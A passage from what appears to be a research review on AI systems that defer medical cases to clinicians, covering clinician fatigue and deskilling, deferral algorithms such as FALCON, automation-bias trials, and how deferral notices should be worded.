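As Mou and colleagues describe it, Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) measured how similar 117,402 preliminary reports by radiology residents were to the final versions that senior staff had reviewed. Similarity fell during each day, with a partial recovery around midday that was smaller towards the end of the week. This fits with fatigue, but similarity doesn't directly measure accuracy, because a supervisor may rewrite a correct report for style or, when tired herself, leave a wrong one unchanged.

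Time of day doesn't always clearly affect accuracy. In *Discrepancies between Radiology Specialists and Residents in Fracture Detection from Musculoskeletal Radiographs*, Huhtanen and colleagues (2023) found no statistically significant increase in errors on evening or night shifts, although residents made more errors at night. According to the paper's *Correction*, 18% of missed diagnoses occurred between 3 and 5 p.m., which the researchers attribute to fatigue. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the films the hospital's radiologists read in those two hours.

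These studies differ on the size and direction of the change, so a hospital can't apply a fatigue curve from one of them to its own night doctor.

### Learning and loss of skill over months

Slower changes can make a deferral rule out of date. If a resident missed 7% of a certain finding last autumn and misses 3% now, a rule trained on last autumn's readings will send her too few cases. New guidelines can cause a rule to send a clinician too many. If a hospital lowers the size at which a lung nodule needs follow-up, a radiologist who still uses the old limit immediately becomes less accurate.

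Working with AI might also change how well clinicians perform without it. The best-known evidence is a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced it and 648 in the three months after. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the fall, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points). Exposure to AI was still associated with lower detection after adjustment for other factors.

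Critics have questioned whether AI caused the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned that other factors may have influenced the findings. The review lists changes in the patients, seasonal variation and trends already under way as possible factors. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so it largely compared an autumn with a winter. The researchers also acknowledged the limits of an observational design, according to the press release on Scimex.

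A later Norwegian trial tested the question differently, following 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
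|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while they had it. The apparent lasting gain, from 31.9% to 36.3%, almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for who performed each colonoscopy. The three endoscopists with the lowest rates before AI performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average. Neither group showed a significant loss of skill.

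The trial can't rule out a fall, however. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland (though the two studies measured different things). The three less experienced endoscopists who did few colonoscopies in the last phase provide almost no evidence either way. Among the experienced endoscopists, three found polyps less often after the AI phase than before it, and three found them more often.

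Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may both be right. The Polish endoscopists were using AI for some patients during the weeks when the study measured their performance without it. The Norwegians had stopped using AI, so any temporary loss in performance could have worn off. A hospital that routes cases resembles the Polish centres because its clinicians would read some cases with AI advice and others without it on the same day.

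A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, found that detection rates in colonoscopies without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, and that the endoscopists who already found the most adenomas improved faster. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal, but over three years, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies, but it included only six endoscopists.

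The Polish result justifies continuing to measure clinicians' unaided performance, but it is too weak for a hospital to build an expected loss of skill into a deferral rule.

### Adding time to the deferral rule

The rule that compares the model with the clinician needs only one change to allow for drift. The clinician's chance of being right now depends on the time $t$ as well as on the case $x$, and the system defers when

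$$P_t(m_t = y \mid x) \ \ge \ \max_k P(y = k \mid x).$$

In the earlier cost example, deferring a case cost 5 units and leaving it with the AI cost 8. If the same clinician is tired and misses 7% of such cases instead of 3%, deferral costs 2 + 7 = 9 units, so the case stays with the AI. The tired clinician is still one percentage point more accurate than the AI, but that saves only 1 unit, less than the 2 units her reading costs.

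Adjusting for the clinician's tiredness reduces the loss only from 9 units to 8, whereas it would be 5 if she were rested. A break or a second reader could therefore help more than a better deferral rule.

Mou and colleagues point out that tracking drift helps only if the better choice changes during the shift. In the example, this happens when the clinician's chance of a miss passes 6%. If her chance of a miss stays between 3% and 5%, the case should go to her at any hour, and a rule that tracks her accuracy makes the same decision as one that doesn't.

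### Counting the cases a clinician has read

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, predict a clinician's accuracy from the number of cases she has received since the session began. Their method, FALCON, assumes a short warm-up followed by a decline. If she has read $\rho$ cases in a session of $L$ cases, her accuracy after the warm-up is

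$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + \exp[k(\rho - \bar\rho L)]}.$$

Here $w_{\text{peak}}$ is the clinician's best accuracy, $w_{\text{base}}$ is the level it declines towards, $\bar\rho L$ is the point where half the decline has happened, and $k$ sets how steep the decline is. With one set of the paper's values and a session of 100 cases, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to about 99% by the fifth case, then falls to 96% after 20 cases and 73% after 60.

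Only deferred cases count towards $\rho$, so each deferral affects how well the clinician will do on later ones. Deferring an easy film to her at 10 p.m. lowers her accuracy at 3 a.m., when she may need it. The system therefore has to plan ahead, which it learns to do through reinforcement learning (trial and error over many simulated sessions). It takes the image and the count so far as inputs, chooses who decides, and receives a point for each correct decision. The researchers also set lower and upper limits on the share of cases deferred, with a penalty that grows automatically while the system is outside them.

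The researchers drew a new fatigue curve at random for every training session to prepare the system for clinicians it was not trained on. A hospital would therefore not need to fit a curve to each clinician, though it would have to assume that its clinicians fall within the simulated range.

FALCON scored higher than four earlier methods on all four test datasets. The score is accuracy averaged over all possible deferral rates.

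| Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Colon tissue | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Photographs that evoke emotions | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| Microscope images of mouse bone | 86.1 | 84.6 |

The advantage depended heavily on how quickly the simulated person tired. When all the methods were trained on the fatigue pattern used in the test, the advantage on the everyday objects was 0.8 points for someone who stayed accurate throughout and 3.8 points for someone with ordinary fatigue. It rose to 5.0 points for someone whose accuracy fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps, though few hospitals would let such a clinician keep working.

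One test used a fatigue curve from an older mammography study, in which radiologists' rate of correct recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. FALCON again did better than the other methods. But the researchers applied the curve to simulated readers of colon tissue images, who made errors at random, so the test shows only that FALCON can handle a decline in accuracy that follows a realistic curve.

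The model also leaves out much of what tires a clinician. It assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers until the next session. The biggest omission at 3 a.m. would be the doctor's other work. If the system has deferred no cases to her since the evening, its count is zero and it treats her as fresh, even though she has been seeing patients for 12 hours.

### Using the time of day and recent results

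Mou and colleagues make no assumption about the shape of the drift. They tested two versions of their method. The simpler one has a separate "defer" score for each period of the day. The other uses a recurrent network, which keeps a running memory of earlier steps. At each step, the network receives the new image and whether the clinician's most recent deferred reading was right. If the system kept the last case instead of deferring it, it carries the previous result forward.

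The medical test used chest X-rays from Stanford and a simulated radiologist. An ordinary rule that ignored the time of day had an average AUROC of 0.792 over 14 findings, and both versions raised this to about 0.837. With a second pattern of fatigue, taken from emergency radiology, the average rose from 0.774 to about 0.807. The gains were largest for findings on which the AI was weak. For fractures, for example, the timetable version raised AUROC from 0.736 to 0.809.

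These gains depend on how the researchers built the simulated radiologist. They took the weekly pattern from Vosshenrich's report comparisons and the accuracy range, 69.5% to 88.5%, from three real radiologists. Drift within that range was too small to change the deferral decisions, so they doubled the differences between weekdays and multiplied the swings within each day by six, or by three for the emergency pattern. The simulated radiologist's accuracy then ranged from about 50%, which is guessing, to 100%. Mou and colleagues describe this as a stress test, not an estimate of how real radiologists perform.

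For a hospital, the most useful result may be that the drift had to be amplified. The Norwegian screening data also suggest that drift has a small effect. A reader's chance of missing a cancer rises from 11.4% at the 10th mammogram in a batch to 14.1% at the 150th. Even for a woman who certainly has cancer, this would raise the cost of deferral in the earlier example by less than 3 units.

A second, more realistic test used everyday photographs and the recorded answers of three online annotators whose accuracy had changed noticeably while they labelled 200 images. The version with recent results beat the ordinary rule by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could have been due to chance. These annotators were unusual, as only 18 of the 2,571 people in the dataset lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and nine of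 those had failed the dataset's attention checks.

The recent results contributed little. In simulations based on the same three annotators, withholding the recent results lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 percentage points, because the network had already learned when each person usually did well or badly. The results helped more when an annotator's accuracy unexpectedly and temporarily dropped by 15 points, raising overall accuracy by up to 0.58 points.

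Even that benefit would be hard to get in a hospital, because the right answer may not be known until a scan the next day or a biopsy the next week. In the simulations, passing on results only every 10 steps cut their largest contribution from 0.36 to 0.15 points. A hospital couldn't use such late results to detect that a doctor is tired tonight, but it could still use them to detect a change over several months.

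Recent results also give a noisy estimate of a doctor's accuracy. Suppose the system must determine whether a doctor misses 3% or 7% of a certain kind of case, and it has 100 of her readings with known answers. If her true rate is 3%, she will miss seven or more about 3% of the time, but if it is 7%, she will miss six or fewer over 40% of the time. She is unlikely to read 100 similar cases in one night, so within a shift the system has to rely mainly on past patterns.

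### Learning while the staff change

Both methods learn from training data in advance. Dang and colleagues' method instead learns during use, as clinicians' availability and reliability change. For each case, the system receives the case information and a list of available clinicians. It scores every possible diagnosis and every clinician on the list, and usually chooses the option with the highest score. It then receives feedback only on whether that choice was right and, if it deferred, on the cost of deferring.

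The system sometimes chooses an option at random, because it would never learn about the alternatives if it always chose the one with the highest score. It gives the results of these random choices extra weight. For example, the result of an option that had a 5% chance of being chosen counts 20 times, to make up for the cases in which that option wasn't chosen.

Dang and colleagues' main theoretical result is that, over $T$ cases, the system's expected regret grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. Regret is the system's total loss minus the total loss of the best single rule of the same linear type, chosen in hindsight. Total regret can keep rising, but the limit on the average per case shrinks towards zero, halving each time the number of cases grows eightfold. The limit rises with the number of diagnoses and clinicians, because the system has more to learn.

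The proof only guarantees that the system approaches the best fixed rule, which may be poor if the case information contains no sign that a doctor is tired. It also assumes that one rule of the simple type can minimise the training loss on every case at once. The sequence of cases, staff and accuracies can vary in any way, but it must not depend on what the system does. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply if deferrals themselves tire the doctor, as they do in FALCON.

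The random choices are a more immediate problem for patients. The options include diagnoses as well as clinicians, and in the version used in the main proof, 10% of choices are random at the 1,000th case. With two possible diagnoses and two doctors on duty, half of those random choices would be diagnoses, so about one film in 20 would get a random diagnosis. A hospital could restrict the random choices to extra readings by clinicians, but that change would require a new proof.

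The main test used 100,000 news articles on four subjects. Three simulated experts each knew two of the subjects, and both the subjects they knew and their availability changed over time. The system chose accurate experts and its own accuracy increased. Other tests used artificial data and human labels of everyday photographs, but none used medical data.

### Recovery, staff records and lost practice

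None of these three studies used its deferral rule to send cases to clinicians. Using such a rule in a hospital would raise problems that the simulations largely leave out.

A system that rarely defers to a clinician can't detect that she has recovered from fatigue. Suppose it estimates that the night doctor misses 7% of a certain kind of film, so it keeps the ones on which its own chance of a miss is 8%. She then sleeps for two hours, and her miss rate returns to 3%. The system sends her none of these films, so it gets no new results and its estimate stays at 7%.

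Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to find out whether the doctor has recovered. In the example, deferring a film rather than keeping it increases the loss by 1 unit if she is still tired and reduces it by 3 units if she has recovered. Deferring therefore lowers the expected loss on that film alone if the chance that she has recovered is above one in four. But one correct reading is very weak evidence of recovery, since even the tired doctor is right 93% of the time. It may be simpler to assume that rest restores her accuracy, as Zhang and colleagues do when they reset the count overnight, or to let her tell the system that she is ready for more cases.

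Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use hourly records of each clinician's accuracy to monitor individual workers, and they want the records used only for deferral decisions. They also want clinicians to be able to override the system when it takes over their cases. The records would be a poor basis for judging staff for the same reason that they are a noisy guide to fatigue. A doctor with seven misses in 100 cases may be no worse than a colleague with three. Clinicians who know that misses count against them may start to call more healthy films abnormal, which would distort the data the system learns from.

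A hospital can avoid much of this by not tracking individuals in real time. In the chest X-ray test, the timetable version did as well as the one that followed the radiologist's results. A timetable based on a whole department's past readings would miss differences between people, but it would not need a running score for each one. Where individual data are necessary, the Norwegian colonoscopy trial is a better model than a manager's dashboard. The national registry identified endoscopists only by an anonymous number, and the participants consented to the use of their data.

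Taking cases away from a clinician could also erode her skill. If her accuracy falls, the system sends her fewer cases, and with less practice her accuracy may fall further. The colonoscopy studies don't test this, because the endoscopists still examined every patient themselves. But practice matters early in a career. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach adequate detection rates. If routing halved a trainee's cases, she would take twice as long to reach such a threshold.

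Experienced readers could fall below recommended volumes too. European guidance cited by Backmann and colleagues suggests 3,500 to 11,000 screening examinations a year. In the main British test of CoDoC, the number of readings per case fell by two-thirds. With the same reduction, a radiologist who now reads 9,000 mammograms a year would read 3,000 if the service shared the remaining work equally. Keeping each reader above the minimum would mean having fewer readers, and so less cover when one is ill or tired.

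A lower limit on deferrals, like the one in FALCON, could be a partial remedy. Zhang and colleagues use it to control the overall split of cases between humans and AI, but a hospital could use it to guarantee each clinician a minimum number of cases. The AI could have handled some of these as well or better, so the hospital should choose cases where the clinician's reading adds little risk, or have her read them alongside the AI.

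## How clinicians respond to AI advice and to its absence

A clinician's accuracy can also depend on what the AI shows her. Most simulations of deferral, like the main CoDoC results, ignore this and use readings that clinicians made without AI as the clinicians' answers to deferred cases. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, point out that this method assumes a clinician who learns that the AI has withheld its answer will decide as she would if there were no AI.

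The deferral rule usually contains the same assumption. It compares the model with $P(m = y \mid x)$, the chance that the clinician is right, and the estimate of that chance comes from unaided readings. The chance that matters in use is

$$P(m = y \mid x, d),$$

where $d$ is what the clinician sees when the case arrives, such as the AI's opinion, a notice that the AI has deferred, or nothing. In the earlier cost example, the clinician missed 3% of findings, so deferral cost 5 units and was worthwhile when the model's chance of a miss was at least 5%. Suppose the notice makes her miss 4% instead. Deferral then costs 6 units and the limit should be 6%, but nobody could discover this from her old readings.

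### Following wrong advice

In most experiments on automation bias in medicine, researchers plant errors in the advice and measure how much worse clinicians do. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

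| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after a wrong suggestion. Wrong suggestions probably have a smaller effect in ordinary work. After the first 10 mammograms, 30% of the suggestions were wrong, which is a high rate for a commercial product. The comparison is also with ratings made after correct suggestions, so part of each difference may come from the help those suggestions gave. And a wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

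An experiment with a no-AI baseline found a smaller effect. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Jabbour and largely the same colleagues, clinicians read vignettes (written case descriptions) of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the 457 participants saw two vignettes without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), accuracy rose by 4.4 points when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points with the biased predictions. On these figures, the advice would bring no average gain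 if about 28% of it came from the biased model, because 0.72 × 4.4 and 0.28 × 11.3 are both about 3.2.

Explanations did not protect the clinicians, even though they showed that the biased model was using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* similarly reports that physicians' second attempts often stayed the same or got worse after a biased answer from a language model, and that showing them the model's reasoning made no difference. That result is very imprecise, with a confidence interval for the odds ratio from about 6 to nearly 5,900. An unchanged answer is also weak evidence of automation bias, since the physician may have ignored the model.

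Wrong AI advice can mislead even physicians trained to evaluate it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which included critical evaluation of its output. They diagnosed six vignettes, with the option of consulting ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of participants chose to consult the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but the trial had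 no untrained group for comparison.

These clinicians were judging test cases, but older software has also misled doctors treating patients. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of automated heart-tracing reports that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or clotting.

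AI advice can also make a clinician more confident without prompting her to re-examine the case. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) recorded why radiology residents revised their mammogram readings after seeing AI output. They changed ratings for mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first impression. Confidence gained this way comes from the AI, so a hospital can't treat it as an independent check on the AI.

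### Ignoring good advice

Clinicians also make the opposite error, under-reliance, by ignoring correct advice. The clearest evidence is a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, using the usual reference material either alone or with a language model. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that the model on its own scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Physicians with the model therefore gained about 2 of the 16 available points.

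One explanation is that the physicians did not know how to prompt the AI. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, using the same vignettes and scoring system. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, list where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis. Among 70 physicians, average scores were 75% with conventional resources and 82% or 85% with the AI, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, so this time the physicians closed more than half of the 12-point gap between conventional resources and the AI alone.

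Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement to the design rather than to a better model, because the AI alone had scored about as well in the earlier trial. But their physicians also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion also had a second chance at each case, which alone may have helped a little.

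*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. That would be reasonable if they did so only on the kinds of case where the algorithm is weak, but a clinician who has seen one bad error may discount the AI on every kind of case. Surveys are a poor way to detect this. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people how much they trusted the system. A hospital needs to know whether clinicians follow the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

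According to Medical Economics, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA* went further, claiming that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it also beats humans and AI together. Everett and colleagues' results fit this only loosely, since the AI alone and the physicians with AI did not differ significantly. Nor is every override a failure. If the AI is right on 90% of cases, a clinician who always agrees with it will also be right on 90%, so her reading will add nothing.

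### Who answers first

When the system sends advice with a case, it can show the advice at once or only after the clinician has recorded an answer. Everett and colleagues compared 27 physicians who saw the AI's analysis first with 43 who answered first and then revised.

| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
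| AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

Neither the score nor the time differed significantly, although the trial was too small to detect score differences of less than about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval, 1.1 to 16).

The last row, from a sample of 58 cases, shows an unexpected problem with asking the physician first. Participants pasted their own answers into the same conversation as the case, and the AI's supposedly independent list then tended to include what they had written, despite instructions to disregard it. Such a second opinion can reassure a physician who is wrong. A simple remedy is for the system to generate the AI's answer from the case alone, store it, and reveal it after the physician has answered. A model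 that reads only the image doesn't have this problem.

These results do not show which order is safer. The AI was very good at these vignettes, so seeing its answer early was usually an advantage. If it had been wrong more often, anchoring (staying too close to the first answer one sees) could have made the AI-first group do worse. The physician-first design lets researchers measure the effect of the advice, because physicians answer both before and after seeing it. The score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. A hospital could collect the same information about deferred cases, but each case would take some extra time.

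### When the AI withholds its advice

Jabbour and colleagues ran the most direct test of the assumption about deferral. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine. The 45 cases came from real patients with acute respiratory failure, who could have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD, any combination of these, or none. The clinicians estimated the likelihood of each condition and decided whether to give its standard treatment (antibiotics for pneumonia, intravenous diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD).

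Every clinician first handled three cases without AI and then six with an AI model that scored each condition from 0 to 100. In three of the six, the model was wrong about at least one condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores. For the other 134, the system replaced scores that were likely to mislead with "the model defers to you" and left the patient's other scores visible. Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that a deferral didn't indicate whether the model had predicted the condition.

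The table covers only the predictions that the system would hide, about 90% of which were wrong.

| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the AI's predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra omissions. Clinicians omitted 31% of needed treatments without AI and 42% when they knew that the AI had deferred. This increase was statistically significant, but the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. In respiratory failure, omitting a needed treatment can be worse than giving an unneeded one, because delayed antibiotics can harm a patient with a severe infection.

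Jabbour and colleagues suggest two explanations. Despite the check at the start, clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the condition was absent. Or the scores still on the screen may have drawn their attention to the conditions that had scores. If the screen shows a score of 85 for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure comes to mind more easily as the full explanation for the patient's illness.

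The clinicians also rated deferred cases as slightly harder, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. If they looked more carefully as a result, it did not prevent the omissions.

An exploratory analysis divided the clinicians by whether they had ever used a decision support tool at work. Among the 181 who had not, the rate of omitted treatments was 30% without AI and 43% after deferral. Among the 78 who had, the rates were 35% and 37%. The study was too small to test this difference formally. The experienced group was also older and more likely to be male and to be physicians rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants. Familiarity with the tools may explain the smaller rise in omissions, but any of these other characteristics might too. Omissions rose by about 10 points among both the physicians and the other practitioners, so length of training made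 little difference.

Everyone did the survey's no-AI cases first, a design weakness that matters for the main result. Omissions rose by almost the same amount in both AI groups, so something common to both might be responsible, such as tiredness, haste or the scores for the other conditions. A shared cause is less likely to explain everything, because unneeded treatments increased in only one group.

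This study also has the usual limits of vignette research. Participants spent about 20 minutes on an online survey, could not examine the patient or order another test, and faced no consequences for a wrong answer. They might have understood deferral better after a few weeks of using the tool.

The choice of which predictions to hide was even less realistic. The researchers used the known diagnoses to find the wrong predictions, and only 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system cannot do this because it has no access to the diagnoses. When a well-calibrated model answers a yes-or-no question, its preferred answer is right at least half the time, however low its confidence. A real system would therefore hide many correct predictions, some of which would have helped. The study was designed to isolate how clinicians respond to a deferral, and it does not estimate the total effect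 of a working system.

### A study in which the notice helped

Bondi and colleagues found a benefit from telling people about deferral. They asked 198 members of the public to decide whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Each participant judged 80 difficult images on which an AI had deferred, 20 with each of four kinds of message. The researchers chose images so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

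| What the participant saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| A notice that the AI had deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56% |
| The notice and the prediction | about 59% |

The figures in the last two rows follow from the averages Bondi and colleagues report for each part of the message. The notice alone raised accuracy by 3.5 points. The researchers think people may have taken it as a sign that an image was hard and concentrated more, but they did not measure how long anyone looked at the images.

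Showing people the AI's prediction lowered their accuracy overall, even though the prediction was right as often as it was wrong. A correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. The loss was larger than the gain because people and the AI had difficulty with the same images. When the AI was right, most people already agreed with it, so there was little room for improvement. When it was wrong, people were close to guessing and easier to sway. People were also more than twice as likely to move towards the AI's answer when they had low confidence in their own. The same could happen with a blurred chest X-ray that neither the model nor the doctor can read well.

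### Why the two studies differ

In both studies, wrong predictions made people perform worse, and hiding those predictions was better than showing them. Both also contradict the assumption that people respond to a deferral as they would if there were no AI, but they disagree about the direction in which the response differs.

The most likely reason is the format of the decision. Clinicians had one question to answer about each photograph, so a notice that the AI had deferred could only mean that the image was difficult. For each patient with respiratory failure, they had three questions, and the AI might answer only two. Those two answers, shown next to the missing one, gave clinicians a ready explanation for the symptoms and a reason to stop looking.

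The baselines also differed. Jabbour and colleagues measured unaided performance before they introduced the AI. In the wildlife study, participants had already practised with AI assistance, and images without a message were mixed in with the others. Participants may have assumed that images without a message were easy and paid them less attention. If so, part of the 3.5 points came from a poor baseline.

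The notice may also have changed the kind of error people made in both studies. The wildlife study mainly reports overall accuracy, on images balanced between the AI's successes and failures. If the notice made people more or less willing to report an animal, the effect might be hard to see in that number. In the clinical study, the overall change was not significant either, and the problem appeared only in the omissions.

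Finally, clinicians have professional habits that members of the public lack, and a decision to treat has consequences that a click on a photograph does not. Bondi and colleagues doubted that their specific findings would hold for other data, uses or levels of expertise. The notice improved the performance of both wildlife experts who took the same survey, but two people are too few to show that expertise makes no difference. The clinical study is more relevant to a hospital, particularly one whose AI reports several findings on each film. The wildlife study may be a better guide to a system that passes on the whole film with no AI output, but neither study ran the equivalent experiment with clinicians.

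### Deferral as a safety mechanism

Jabbour and colleagues quote a 2026 article in *Nature Medicine* by Azad, Krumholz and Saria that describes deferral to humans as a "first-class safety mechanism". Deferral can make care safer because a clinician cannot copy a wrong answer she never sees, and a system that can defer does not have to answer when it is uncertain. In the clinical study, deferral prevented the 15-point rise in unneeded treatments that the wrong predictions caused.

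Whether deferral makes the whole service safer depends on how much the AI's advice helps in the cases it still answers. In the study, the system withheld 28 of 135 predictions and showed the other 107. Suppose deferral raises omissions by 11 percentage points on the 28, and each condition is equally common in both sets. To offset this, advice on the 107 would have to reduce omissions by 11 × 28 / 107, or about 2.9 points. That seems achievable, given that good advice raised accuracy by 4.4 points in the *JAMA* study. But a system that defers half its predictions would need the remaining advice to reduce omissions by the full 11 points.

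The calculation also shows why the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps is a misleading measure of deferral. A system can always improve that figure by deferring more cases, and the additional omissions then appear in the clinicians' results. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, similarly notes that human review in general depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Deferral is a reasonable safeguard against one kind of error, but a hospital should count it as a safety measure only after checking what clinicians do with the deferred cases.

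### Writing the hand-off message

Researchers have tested several kinds of message or advice that a system could send with a case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested one of the few designed specifically to counter automation bias. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six vignettes, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three different language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9).

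The trial can't show whether the traffic light or the information about general accuracy helped. The traffic light probably helped more, since general accuracy is the same for every case and can't identify the bad recommendations. The errors may also have been easy for the traffic light to flag. Other models can often spot an error inserted on purpose, but they are less likely to spot one they would have made themselves.

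| Message or display | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral on some conditions, scores for the rest (Jabbour and colleagues) | 134 clinicians | More omissions than without AI |
| Notice of deferral and nothing else (Bondi and colleagues) | 198 members of the public | Accuracy rose by 3.5 points |
| Notice of deferral with the AI's prediction (Bondi and colleagues) | The same 198 people | About 3 points lower than with the notice alone |
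| AI's analysis after the physician's own answer (Everett and colleagues) | 43 physicians | Score rose from 75% to 82% |
| AI's recommendation with a traffic light and its benchmark accuracy | 72 physicians in two groups | 7.6 points higher than with the recommendation alone |

The guided deferral pilot described earlier, in which participants answered before seeing any guidance, belongs with these designs. None of these studies compared wordings of a notice that the AI has deferred, so any advice on wording is inferred from the errors people made.

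The first inference is that the message should state plainly that the AI has given no result and that the condition may be present. The phrase "defers to you" has no obvious clinical meaning. The clinicians in the study read a proper explanation once, before they started, and may have forgotten it by the sixth case. Repeating it on each deferred case would add only a few words.

The message should also name what the AI has not assessed, because a blank space next to "pneumonia" is easy to mistake for a negative result. Naming the condition is probably not enough, though, because the clinicians in the study had to answer for all three conditions and still omitted more treatments. If the visible scores caused the problem, it would be better to hide all of them until the clinician has recorded her first opinion, and then reveal only the high-confidence ones. This combines selective prediction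 with the physician-first order, and it would be worth testing against the display Jabbour and colleagues used.

A factual reason for deferring a case, such as "the image is blurred" or "the model was not validated for children under seven", helps the doctor decide what to do next, which might be to repeat the film or call someone who reads children's films. But a reason such as "uncertain about a possible small collapsed lung" reveals the model's opinion, which the deferral was supposed to withhold.

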